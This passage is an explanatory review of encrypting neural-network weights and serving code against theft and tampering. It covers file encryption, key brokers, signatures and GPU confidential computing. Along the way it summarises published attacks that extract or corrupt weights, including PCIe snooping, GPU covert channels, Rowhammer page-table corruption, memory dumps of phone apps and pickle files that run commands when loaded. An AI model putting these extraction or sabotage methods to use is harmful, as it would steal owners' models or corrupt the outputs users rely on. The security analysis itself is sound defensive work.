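# Encrypting neural networks and the code that runs them as a defence against cyber-attack

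## How a neural network runs and where it can be attacked

Encrypting a neural network means keeping its learned numbers (its weights), and sometimes the code that computes with them, in a form that nobody can use without a secret key. The aim is to stop people from copying the network, altering it or spying on those who use it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on models that run on rented machines, estimates that training a leading model takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing, while a thief can run a stolen copy for almost nothing. Engineers have proposed encrypting the model file, running the model inside protected processors, scrambling its weights, calculating directly on encrypted numbers, and rewriting the program so that nobody can follow it. These methods differ enormously in the resources they need, and most protect a model for only part of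 its route through a computer.

### What the "code" consists of

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. Running a trained network this way is called inference. Protecting a network's "code" could mean protecting any of several parts. At the top is the serving software, commonly vLLM or PyTorch, which accepts requests, loads the model and manages memory. It launches kernels, small programs that run on the graphics processor (GPU) and do the arithmetic. The architecture specifies the number, type and size of the network's layers and how they connect. At the bottom are the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training.

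The serving software and the kernels are mostly standard parts. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) notes that developers prefer the ready-made kernels in the GPU maker's libraries, so many unrelated models use the same kernels. An architecture usually fits in a short file. The money spent on training goes towards producing the weights.

A single neuron is enough to show this, and it will serve as the example from here on. Its secret weights are (3, −2). It receives the input (5, 4), multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds the results:

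3·5 + (−2)·4 = 15 − 8 = 7

A real neuron usually also adds a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, but this example omits both steps. If the weights are changed to (1, 1) and the code stays the same, the output becomes 9. A fully connected layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs has *m·n* weights, so this neuron has 2·1 = 2. The largest network that Zhu and colleagues attacked, the image classifier VGG16, has about 15 million parameters (weights and biases), and the smallest language model that Jain and colleagues tested has 8 billion. *BarraCUDA*, a paper on extracting weights from small GPUs inside commercial products, says that much of the intellectual property in such products lies in the exact values of the parameters.

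A thief gains little from kernels that anyone can download, but they still need protection against sabotage. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed one branch instruction in a matrix library held in GPU memory and left the weights alone. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, roughly what random guessing among a thousand classes would give.

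### From disk to output

The model starts as a file on a disk. Unless the owner has encrypted it, the file holds the weights as plaintext, or readable data. When the service starts, the serving software reads the file into host memory, the ordinary memory of the computer that houses the GPU. Full-disk encryption no longer protects the weights at this point, because the operating system decrypts the data as it reads it.

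The weights then cross a connection called PCIe into GPU memory, the fast memory beside the graphics processor. On an unprotected machine they cross it as plaintext too. Jain and colleagues found that traffic peaked during this loading phase, at about 6 gigabytes per second on a link that can carry 32. Afterwards the link carries fairly little traffic. The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, unchanged across possibly millions of requests, and the usual software stores them in large contiguous blocks.

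When a request arrives for the neuron, the host copies the inputs (5, 4) into GPU memory and sends a launch command with the addresses of the kernel and the data. The GPU fetches the weight 3 and the input 5 into registers, tiny storage cells beside the arithmetic circuits, and multiplies them. It does the same with −2 and 4, then adds the two products and writes the result, 7, to GPU memory for the host to collect. A language model runs all its layers this way for every token (word fragment) it produces, reading the weights again each time.

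| Stage | Where the weights are | Without special protection | Who can get at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Model file on disk | Plaintext, unless the owner encrypts the file or disk | Anyone who copies the file |
| Loading | Host memory | Plaintext | Host operator, or an intruder with administrator rights |
| Transfer | PCIe connection | Plaintext | Someone with a probe on the connection |
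| Between requests | GPU memory | Plaintext | Host operator, or a tenant who breaks the isolation |
| Calculation | GPU caches and registers | Plaintext | Hard to read directly, but timing and power use can leak information |

Large models can be attacked in more places because they do not fit on one GPU. Pieces of the model and intermediate results travel over fast links between GPUs and over the network between racks. Network cards can also read and write GPU memory directly, using GPUDirect RDMA (*SigmaTrace*, 2026). Protecting only the host's processor and memory therefore leaves some paths to the weights open.

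Jain and colleagues say that GPU memory is left in plaintext because kernels need the weights at full memory speed on every pass, and decrypting them each time would add too much overhead. They assert this without measuring it, but it matches how the machines work today. According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), many research prototypes of protected GPUs that lack hardware support from the GPU vendor also leave GPU memory readable to anyone with physical access to it. Such an attacker could use a cold boot attack, which involves chilling the memory chips so that their contents survive a reset.

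### Keys, ciphertexts and the central difficulty

Encryption combines readable data, called plaintext, with a key, a secret string of bits, to produce ciphertext that looks random. Encryption is written c = E(k, m) and decryption m = D(k, c), where m is the plaintext, k the key and c the ciphertext. Some schemes use a pair of keys, a public one to encrypt and a private one to decrypt. A typical key is 32 bytes long, while the 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Encryption is useful mainly because it leaves only 32 bytes to guard instead of 16 gigabytes. Its main weakness is that anyone who gets both the key and the encrypted file can recover the model.

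A defender may want secrecy, integrity or availability, and encryption provides some of these better than others. For the neuron, secrecy means no unauthorised person learns the values (3, −2). Integrity means nobody can change the 3 without being detected. Availability means the neuron produces an output when a legitimate user sends an input.

Encrypting data does not necessarily prevent an attacker from altering it. Some widely used ciphers combine each bit of plaintext with one bit of a random-looking stream derived from the key, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. The weight 3, stored as an eight-bit signed number, is 00000011. An attacker who cannot read the weight but knows where it is in the file can flip the first bit of its ciphertext. The weight then decrypts to 10000011, which is −125, and the neuron returns −633 instead of 7.

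Authenticated encryption fixes this weakness. It produces a tag along with the ciphertext, a short check value that depends on the key and every bit of the data. The recipient's software recomputes the tag before using the file and rejects the file if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key has no practical way to produce a tag that matches an altered file.

Encryption cannot guarantee availability, because a machine's operator can always switch it off. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, which describes the company's design for protected model serving, acknowledges that an operator can refuse to start a workload or terminate one that is running. Encryption also adds a small risk to availability, because an owner who loses the only key loses the model.

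All of this works well for encryption at rest (in storage) and in transit (between machines or chips), but encryption in use, while the processor calculates, is harder. Suppose that encryption turns the weights (3, −2) into (201, 87). A GPU that multiplies these with the input gets 201·5 + 87·4 = 1353, and decrypting 1353 does not give the correct result, 3·5 − 2·4 = 7. Good ordinary ciphers destroy the arithmetic relations that the neuron needs. The machine therefore has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply, and at that moment it contains both the key and the plaintext weights. Encrypting the file only delays an attacker who controls that machine.

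There are broadly two ways to run an encrypted network. One is to decrypt it only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read. The other is to do the network's multiplications on disguised numbers, for instance with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on ciphertexts.

### Who attacks, and from where

What a defence has to cover depends on who is attacking. An outside intruder starts with no access and gets in through a stolen password or a software flaw. Jain and colleagues give the example of the XZ Utils backdoor, where one compromised software package allowed access over the network to otherwise isolated machines. An intruder who reaches only the storage system gains nothing from an encrypted model file, but one who gains administrator rights on the serving machine is in nearly the same position as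 its operator.

Cloud companies share expensive GPUs between customers, so an attacker may be a fellow tenant who rents part of the same hardware. The isolation between customers has proved weaker than advertised. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination that let one program read data another had left in the chip's fast working memory. The security firm used it to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model. On one AMD card, each run of a program on the GPU could leak about 5.5 megabytes.

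Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) describe a newer, milder leak in *PAGE404*. They timed data moving between the processor's memory and the GPU's memory on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins the two chips. From inside one partition of the GPU, they could tell which of several language models was running in another, with an accuracy around or above 90 percent. They could also estimate the length of the text it was processing to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA replied that it did not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse. That seems fair as far as theft of the weights goes, since a model can't be rebuilt from the length of its prompts, but a hospital or a law firm might still object to revealing this much about its use of a model.

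The host operator controls the operating system, the hardware and the building, and is the hardest to defend against. It may be a cloud company, or a customer who has bought a device containing the model. NVIDIA points out that more than one party has reason for distrust. The model owner fears that the operator will copy the weights, the operator fears malicious code in the owner's software, and the people whose data passes through the model have reason to distrust both.

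An insider, employed by the model owner or the operator, may have legitimate access to the key, in which case a stronger cipher would not help. An ordinary user can only send inputs and receive outputs, but can still copy some of what the model does by studying enough of its outputs. Encrypting the weights does not prevent this attack, which is called model extraction.

### Hermes: weights on the wire

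Zhu and colleagues showed that weights are exposed during use. They considered a company that sells its model inside a machine, and a customer who wants to stop paying the licence fee. They assumed that the machine had secure start-up, full-disk encryption and a trusted execution environment on the host. These protections left the PCIe connection exposed, and they recorded its traffic with a commercial protocol analyser.

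The raw recording is hard to interpret. One inference by a small digit-recognition network produced 1,077,756 data packets on one of Zhu and colleagues' test cards. Around 20,000 were useful, and many arrived out of order. To interpret them, the researchers had prepared a reference database by sending known data across the connection to learn what the GPU's commands look like, and by running known models to learn which kernel belongs to which type of layer.

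Once they had the database, they ran the victim model on a single image. They put the packets back in order by matching each reply to its request, then worked backwards from the launch commands. Each command contains the address of a kernel, which reveals the type of layer. It also contains the addresses of the data the kernel works on, which can be matched to the earlier transfer that carried the weights. For the example neuron, an eavesdropper would find a launch command pointing to some address, search the recording for data sent to that address earlier, and read off 3 and −2.

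The reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes for each of three image networks, on three generations of NVIDIA cards. The copies had the same parameters as the originals and identical accuracy on test sets of 10,000 images.

The attack requires physical access to the machine, and the models attacked had at most 15 million parameters. Jain and colleagues later repeated it only in emulation. They recorded the transfers in software, replayed them as if from a probe, and rebuilt a simple two-class image classifier. These results are weak evidence about language models a thousand times larger. But the weakness does not depend on size, because a large model's weights cross the same kind of connection. The eavesdropper must be recording when they cross, which for a language model is usually at start-up, though a host operator can make them cross again by restarting the service.

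### TunneLs, and what it takes to read GPU memory

Jain and colleagues pair Hermes with a second attack, which they call TunnelS. They say that a separate host with a modified driver copies out the contents of GPU memory at high speed, without any access to the victim's machine. The original paper, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), does not show this. It demonstrates something narrower, and the difference matters when deciding what to defend against.

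Zhang and colleagues studied Multi-Instance GPU, an NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU into partitions for different customers. They found that all partitions share one component, the last-level translation lookaside buffer, which is a small store of recently used address translations. NVIDIA had claimed that each partition has its own isolated path through the whole memory system. A memory access takes fewer than 850 clock cycles when the buffer holds the translation it needs, and more than 1,250 when it doesn't.

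An attacker can use that difference to send data. A trojan, a malicious component hidden in the victim's own software, pushes translations out of one half of the shared buffer to send a 0 and out of the other half to send a 1. The attacker's program, running in another partition, repeatedly times its own memory accesses to detect which half has become slow. On a commercial cloud service, the channel carried about 31,000 bits per second with around 99.8 percent accuracy.

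At that rate, a 16-gigabyte model would take about 48 days to extract, while the VGG16 network, at four bytes per parameter, would take a little over four hours. More importantly, the trojan must already be inside the victim's program, where it can read the weights after decryption. The channel lets the trojan send the weights out, but it does not give the attacker's partition access to the victim's memory.

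Zhang and colleagues also copied the entire GPU memory, to study how the GPU organises its addresses. They did this by adding a function to NVIDIA's driver on the host machine. A malicious host operator could also install a modified driver, and so could copy the memory without needing an exploit. Jain and colleagues show how an attacker could use such a dump to reconstruct a model. Knowing the model's architecture and one correct pair of input and output, they tried different orders for the contiguous blocks of memory until the model gave the right output. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model within about eight hours.

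GPUBreach is better evidence that one tenant can read another's GPU memory. Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the rows next to them. They flipped a bit in a page table, the GPU's map of which physical memory a program may use. The corrupted entry gave the attacking program control over its own page table, which let it read and write all of GPU memory. They report extracting weights from a running language-model server this way, and they used the same access to alter the matrix library described earlier.

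Lin and colleagues showed this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out, with its memory error correction switched off. Switching it on uses about 6 percent of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10 percent, and they found two cloud providers that left it off by default. Error correction blocks the attack as they built it, but they warn that attacks on ordinary computer memory have got past similar protection by flipping more bits at once. The larger data-centre GPUs use a different type of memory, on which they knew of no successful Rowhammer attack.

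## Encrypting the stored model file

The simplest proposal is to encrypt the file that holds the weights and keep the key somewhere else. The usual version has two layers of keys. For the neuron with the weights W = (3, −2), it works like this:

1. The model owner's software generates a random data key *k* and encrypts the weights with it: c = E(k, W).
2. It encrypts the data key with a second key, the master key *K*: w = E(K, k). Cryptographers call this wrapping the key.
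3. The owner distributes c and w together in one file and leaves *K* with a key broker, a service that hands out keys only under set conditions, such as a paid licence.
4. Software on the receiving machine requests *K*. If the conditions hold, the broker sends it.
5. The software unwraps the data key, k = D(K, w), checks that nobody has altered the ciphertext, and decrypts the weights, W = D(k, c).

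Encrypting the data key with a master key saves work when the master key changes. For a 16-gigabyte model, the owner re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. A former customer who kept the old master key and the old file can still decrypt the model.

### CryptoTensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) built this scheme into a file format for language models. The format is based on Safetensors, a popular format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights, usually one matrix), and the weights follow. Serving software can read the header and fetch only the tensors it needs, which would be impossible if the owner encrypted the whole file. CryptoTensors therefore leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor separately,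 but anyone who has the file can still work out much of the architecture from the names and shapes.

Every tensor gets its own data key and its own initialisation vector, a value that gives stream-based ciphers such as AES-GCM, which they used in their tests, a fresh stream each time. Combining data with the stream is written ⊕. Suppose an owner used the same stream s for a public model m₁ and a private, customised version m₂. An attacker could combine the two ciphertexts and cancel the stream:

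(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Since m₁ is public, the attacker could then calculate m₂ without any key.

The header also holds the wrapped keys, the authentication tags, the conditions for using the model and a digital signature over all of this. These additions take up about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 kilobytes for a model with 32 billion weights. At load time, the software checks the signature and then the local conditions. It sends the header and some measurements of the machine to the broker, which applies its own conditions before returning the master key.

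The local conditions are weak because a user who controls the machine can remove the check from the loading software. The header specifies where to find the key that verifies the signature, so a forger could point to their own key. The loader must therefore have an independent way to confirm that the key is the owner's, and the format allows certificates for this.

Owners can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a tenth of them in an 8-billion-weight model added about 5 percent to the time needed to save it. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that encrypting just the proprietary parts could give strong secrecy, but they did not test what a thief could do with the rest. In the format as they describe it, an attacker could alter an unencrypted tensor without detection, because the signature covers only the header and the tags cover only the encrypted tensors.

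The scheme's security depends on a trustworthy broker, which the paper assumes exists. The paper leaves protecting the broker and distributing keys out of scope, and considers only an attacker who has the file but no key. These limits are reasonable for a file format, but they exclude the harder problems. Someone who breaks into the broker can decrypt every model whose key is stored there, and a dishonest customer receives the key legitimately.

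### What decryption costs at load time

Zhu, Li and colleagues timed the loading of six Qwen3 language models in vLLM and in Transformers, Hugging Face's own library. Three of the six are enough to show the pattern:

| Weights | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 2.1 s |
| 8 billion | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
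| 32 billion | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

The paper reports an average loading slowdown of about 8 times in vLLM, but its own measurements range from 6 to 20 times and average about 13. After loading, the encrypted models ran as fast as the unencrypted ones, because the software decrypts each tensor once and keeps the plaintext in memory.

The cipher causes little of the delay. Loading one tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055. Copying the data between buffers and into Python objects took nearly all the rest, so a better-written loader could remove most of the delay. At the same decryption speed, a 16-gigabyte model would take about three seconds to decrypt.

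The comparison also depends on where the file is stored. The tests used an ordinary hard disk, which cannot deliver 61 gigabytes in 7.6 seconds, so the operating system had presumably cached the files in memory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that a new server with a file the size of a 70-billion-weight model took 40.7 minutes to start when it had to download the file from cloud storage, and 11.7 seconds when the machine already had a copy. A few minutes of decryption would add little to the first startup time but would make up most of the second.

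### Files that run code when opened

Secrecy protects the model's owner, but the person who opens the file faces a different danger, because some model formats contain instructions as well as numbers. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can import and call any function on the machine. An attacker can write a file that calls the function for running operating-system commands, and the attacker's chosen command then runs as soon as the victim loads the model, before any inference.

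Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle files in 929 (9.3 percent) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. One of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) notes that people have already identified many malicious repositories on Hugging Face.

Scanners check model files for suspicious commands before the files are loaded, with mixed results. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. ModelScan missed every file that used a new trick of editing a lookup table so that an innocent-looking number later stands for a dangerous function. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged only 0.7 percent of harmless ones, but they had assembled the benchmark themselves. A loader can instead permit only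 approved functions, but one such loader, PickleBall, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

Encrypting a pickle file does not make it safer to open. If an attacker made the file, it still decrypts correctly, its authentication tag matches, and the command they hid in it runs. Encryption also makes defence harder, because a download site cannot scan the contents of an encrypted file.

Code-free formats such as Safetensors solve this problem by storing only numbers and descriptions of them, but they still depend on the software that reads them. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, found that one of Apple's hand-gesture models crashes Apple's machine-learning library when loaded, apparently because the library reads the weights without checking where they end. Apple reproduced the crash but did not consider it a security problem, and the researchers agree.

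### Signatures and who checks them

A tag from authenticated encryption proves only that someone with the secret key made the file. Every licensed customer has that key and could produce an altered model with a valid tag. A digital signature avoids this because the owner signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

| Protection | Stranger reads the weights | Stranger alters the file | Customer with the decryption key alters the file | File runs code when opened |
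|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated encryption | Prevents | Detects | Does not detect | Does not prevent |
| Signature | Does not prevent | Detects | Detects | Does not prevent, but identifies the signer |
| Code-free format | Does not prevent | Does not detect | Does not detect | Prevents, barring bugs in the loader |

An owner needs all three protections to cover all four columns. Even then, a correctly signed file can contain harmful behaviour that its maker trained into the weights.

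The industry now has a common format for model signatures. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free signing tool in April 2025, and in June OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, formalised the tool's format as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The tool computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Owners can use an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, which ties signatures to a user's login identity and records them in a log (*Sentry*, 2025). According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, by NVIDIA, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

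Far fewer people verify signatures than could. Kliukovkin reports that checking them is still manual when a server downloads a model, and has proposed automating the check in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. The check need not slow delivery much, since computing the hash while the file downloads added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, compared with up to 53 percent for a separate pass afterwards.

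Signatures may also cover less than users assume, because publishers often leave the templates and settings that accompany a model unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these templates and settings. Signing them together with the model, and checking the whole bundle when the model runs, stops that attack. Legitimate changes to the weights also invalidate a signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each round of extra training or compression requires a new signature, often from a different organisation.

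### Encrypted models in phone apps

Encryption is harder to rely on for model files stored on phones, because the phone's owner may be the attacker. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41 percent) shipped their models unencrypted, so anyone could copy them out of the app package. On Google Play, 26 percent of apps with on-device models encrypted them, compared with 66 percent in the largest Chinese sample.

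The researchers then attacked 82 of the apps that did use encryption. They ran the apps on their own phones and used Frida, a tool that inserts code into a running program, to copy the decrypted model just before each app released the memory holding it. When this failed, they searched the rest of the app's memory or intercepted the loading and decryption functions.

They got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 apps and recovered the model from 18. They report this as 66 percent, though 18 of 29 is 62 percent. Either figure comes from a small sample, chosen partly for popularity, and they failed with many of the other apps only because those required a local phone number or bank account. But the method was deliberately simple, and 347 apps shared the 18 models and their protection. One loan app encrypted each model, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too, but they still found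 the plaintext in memory.

Later findings are mixed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, reports that an automated tool called DeMistify reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps. It also describes a large comparison in which methods for reading models from memory worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that home-made encryption and unusual software still make extraction laborious. Encryption on a phone seems to make extraction take more time and skill, which may be enough to protect a cheap model but probably not a valuable one.

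Some of the largest companies still leave models readable. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered the model from SafetyCore, a Google component that classifies sensitive images on Android phones, without running it. Agyemang and colleagues examined 1,137 model files and components from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368, although some of these findings rest on a weak test that a block of identical numbers would pass. Apple protects its built-in models against alteration with a signed system volume that the device verifies when it starts. On a virtual iPhone with that protection disabled, the researchers changed 16 bytes in a weight file of a model that predicts whom the user will contact. They observed no further check when the model loaded, and its answer changed on seven of eight test inputs.

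### From the stolen disk to the running model

File encryption works well against someone who gets only the file. A stolen disk or leaked backup yields ciphertext, as long as it does not also contain the key. Secure web connections already protect most downloads from eavesdroppers, but this protection ends when the data arrives, as Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body. An encrypted model file stays encrypted on every server and disk it passes through afterwards.

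The protection ends when the model loads. *Breaking SafetyCore* explains that an attacker with administrator rights can intercept the weights as the loading function receives them. Most inference software is open source, so this function is easy to find. The CryptoTensors loader leaves plaintext weights in host memory before they travel to the GPU, so the eavesdropping and memory-copying attacks of the previous section still work. A stricter broker could release the key only to a machine that proves, through attestation, that it will decrypt the model where its operator cannot read it. According to Kliukovkin, KServe has already adopted code that decrypts models inside a trusted execution environment.

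## Running the model inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), isolated from the machine's operator, is meant to give a key broker a safe place to send the decryption key. The weights arrive encrypted, and software inside the TEE decrypts them. For a language model, the TEE has to include the GPU as well as the main processor, because the weights spend nearly all their time in GPU memory. This arrangement is usually called confidential computing. NVIDIA first offered it in full on the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU.

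### A wall around the processor and the GPU

On the host, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host operator never receives. On the GPU, confidential mode turns on firewalls that stop the host from reading its protected memory. It also closes the debugging ports and switches off the performance counters, because detailed timings could leak information about the model.

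The example neuron's weights, (3, −2), reach this environment in seven steps. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes most of them, and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

1. Measured start-up. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The processor and the GPU each record hashes, called measurements, of the software and settings they start with.
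2. Key agreement. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key, using a method that keeps the key secret even from someone who records the whole exchange.
3. Attestation. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns that number with its measurements, signed with a key that traces back to a private key built into the chip. A verifier checks the signature, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the chip's certificate, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's list of correct values. The processor supplies a similar signed report about the virtual machine.
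4. Key release. The key broker examines this evidence and, if it is satisfied, sends the key for the model file.
5. Decryption. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the file. The values 3 and −2 now exist as plaintext, but only in memory that the host cannot read.
6. Transfer. The driver encrypts the weights again, this time with the session key, and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a patch of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches it, decrypts it and stores the weights in its protected memory.
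7. Inference. The GPU calculates 15 − 8 = 7, encrypts the 7 and returns it through another bounce buffer.

The eavesdropper in the Hermes attack would now record only ciphertext on the PCIe connection. Both ends also count their messages and mix the count into the encryption, so replaying a recorded message causes an error. The GPU's firewall blocks a host operator with a modified driver. Attacks that rely on tenants sharing a GPU don't apply either, because the virtual machine in these modes has one or more entire GPUs to itself.

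Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is secure. If a host operator adds a line to the serving software that writes the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the broker can refuse the key. But if a flaw in the approved software already writes the weights to disk, the measurement still matches and the broker sends the key. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against vulnerabilities in applications, and that each application has to secure its own network connections to other applications.

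Schambach and colleagues point out a simpler weakness. Many cloud services manage their programs with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running program's environment. If that environment is a confidential virtual machine, the administrator can act as its most privileged user despite the hardware protection. To prevent this, they measure the running application as well as the virtual machine, give the key only to the application, and disable the functions that would let an administrator copy its memory. Their key broker also runs in its own TEE, so a model owner can attest the broker before trusting it. This partly solves a problem that CryptoTensors left open.

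Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program, while TDX protects an entire virtual machine. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX much easier to use for complex software, but it requires the model owner to trust a full operating system and its services. With SGX, the trusted software can be limited to the program and a thin layer beneath it.

Whatever the size of the protected area, the owner has to trust the companies that built the hardware. NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the correct measurements and runs the service for checking whether certificates are still valid. Outsiders can check only some of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent security study, offers reasoned guesses about how some components work because its experiments could not reach them.

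### Tying the key to the machine

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released a proposed open standard for the key-release step, called Weight Custody Manifest. A model's builder signs a list of conditions for decrypting the weights, which stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets those conditions. OPAQUE intends the standard for builders whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, such as a cloud that keeps data within one country. A contract can forbid these customers from copying the weights, but without something like this standard the builder has no technical way to enforce it.

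Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange. The protected program asks the broker for a challenge, a value that works only once. The processor (and the GPU, if the conditions require it) then produces attestation evidence that binds together the challenge, a measurement of the running program, and a transport key the program has just created. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, their revocation status, and whether the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the model's key so that only the attested program can open it.

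Each of the three items prevents one form of cheating. Without the challenge, an operator could save an unmodified machine's report and present it again after changing the software. Without the measurement, an operator could run any program on genuine hardware undetected. The transport key stops an operator from obtaining the model key by forwarding an unmodified machine's report, because the model key is sent encrypted and only that machine can decrypt it.

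OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The publicly downloadable demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so no part of it is hidden from the rest. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files. This supports the software's consistency, but a builder would still need to test separately, on the actual machine, whether the chip keeps its secrets.

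Even after a successful hardware test, a valid signature could come from an attacker who had extracted the key from the chip, and it would look the same as one the chip made. Researchers have extracted such keys, as in the TEE.fail attack of 2025. Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE refers to this kind of research but does not claim to have solved the problem.

The standard also lets a builder withdraw access later. A broker can refuse the next request for a key, but a machine that has already decrypted the weights no longer needs the broker. Stopping that machine depends on the approved software halting when access is withdrawn.

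### What the laboratories asked for and what exists

AI companies and their advisers called for this kind of protection before the hardware could provide it for large models. In *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, OpenAI asked for "trusted computing" on AI accelerators. It wanted GPUs to be able to prove that they are genuine, and weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. It also wanted owners to be able to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that a stolen file would be useless on any other hardware.

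The same month, the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It catalogued 38 ways of attacking a model's weights and recommended confidential computing to protect them during use, along with simpler measures such as keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access. In 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems*, which examines how to design a service that decrypts sensitive data only inside a TEE, and what can go wrong in building one.

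NVIDIA had released the H100's confidential mode for general use in February 2024, before OpenAI made its request. But that mode gave each virtual machine only one GPU, and the largest models need several. NVIDIA then added a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed encryption between the GPUs to improve performance. According to the August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), an attacker with full control of the host could collect ciphertext and try to break it, and the only way to replace the encryption keys is to shut down the virtual machine and start again.

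The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's August 2025 software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, but by 2026 NVIDIA listed its B200 and B300 servers as supporting up to eight. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now includes the newer Rubin platform. Google Cloud rents machines with one confidential H100, and NVIDIA has published a reference design in which a broker releases model keys to attested Kubernetes programs. Most of what OpenAI asked for is therefore available to buy, but most inference still runs without any such protection, if Jain and colleagues are right.

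Running a model across several servers in protected hardware remains difficult. Confidential mode stops network cards from using GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the host processor and its bounce buffers when it leaves one server and again when it enters another. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, note that this complicates a common design in which one group of GPUs processes the prompts and another generates the answers. They did not measure the slowdown. A newer standard, TDISP, would remove the bounce buffers by letting a GPU or a network card join the protected environment directly, but every component along the data's path must support it.

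### Weights in GPU memory

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted inside the hardware. Asad and Grunseid write that they always do, even in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues say that the weights are stored in GPU memory as plaintext and that access controls restrict who can read them. According to NVIDIA's documents, the answer depends on the chip.

Jain and colleagues are right about Hopper GPUs, which work at full speed on unencrypted data in unencrypted memory. NVIDIA explains in a white paper on the H100 that the processor and its memory share a single package, so there are no exposed wires between them for an ordinary probe to tap.

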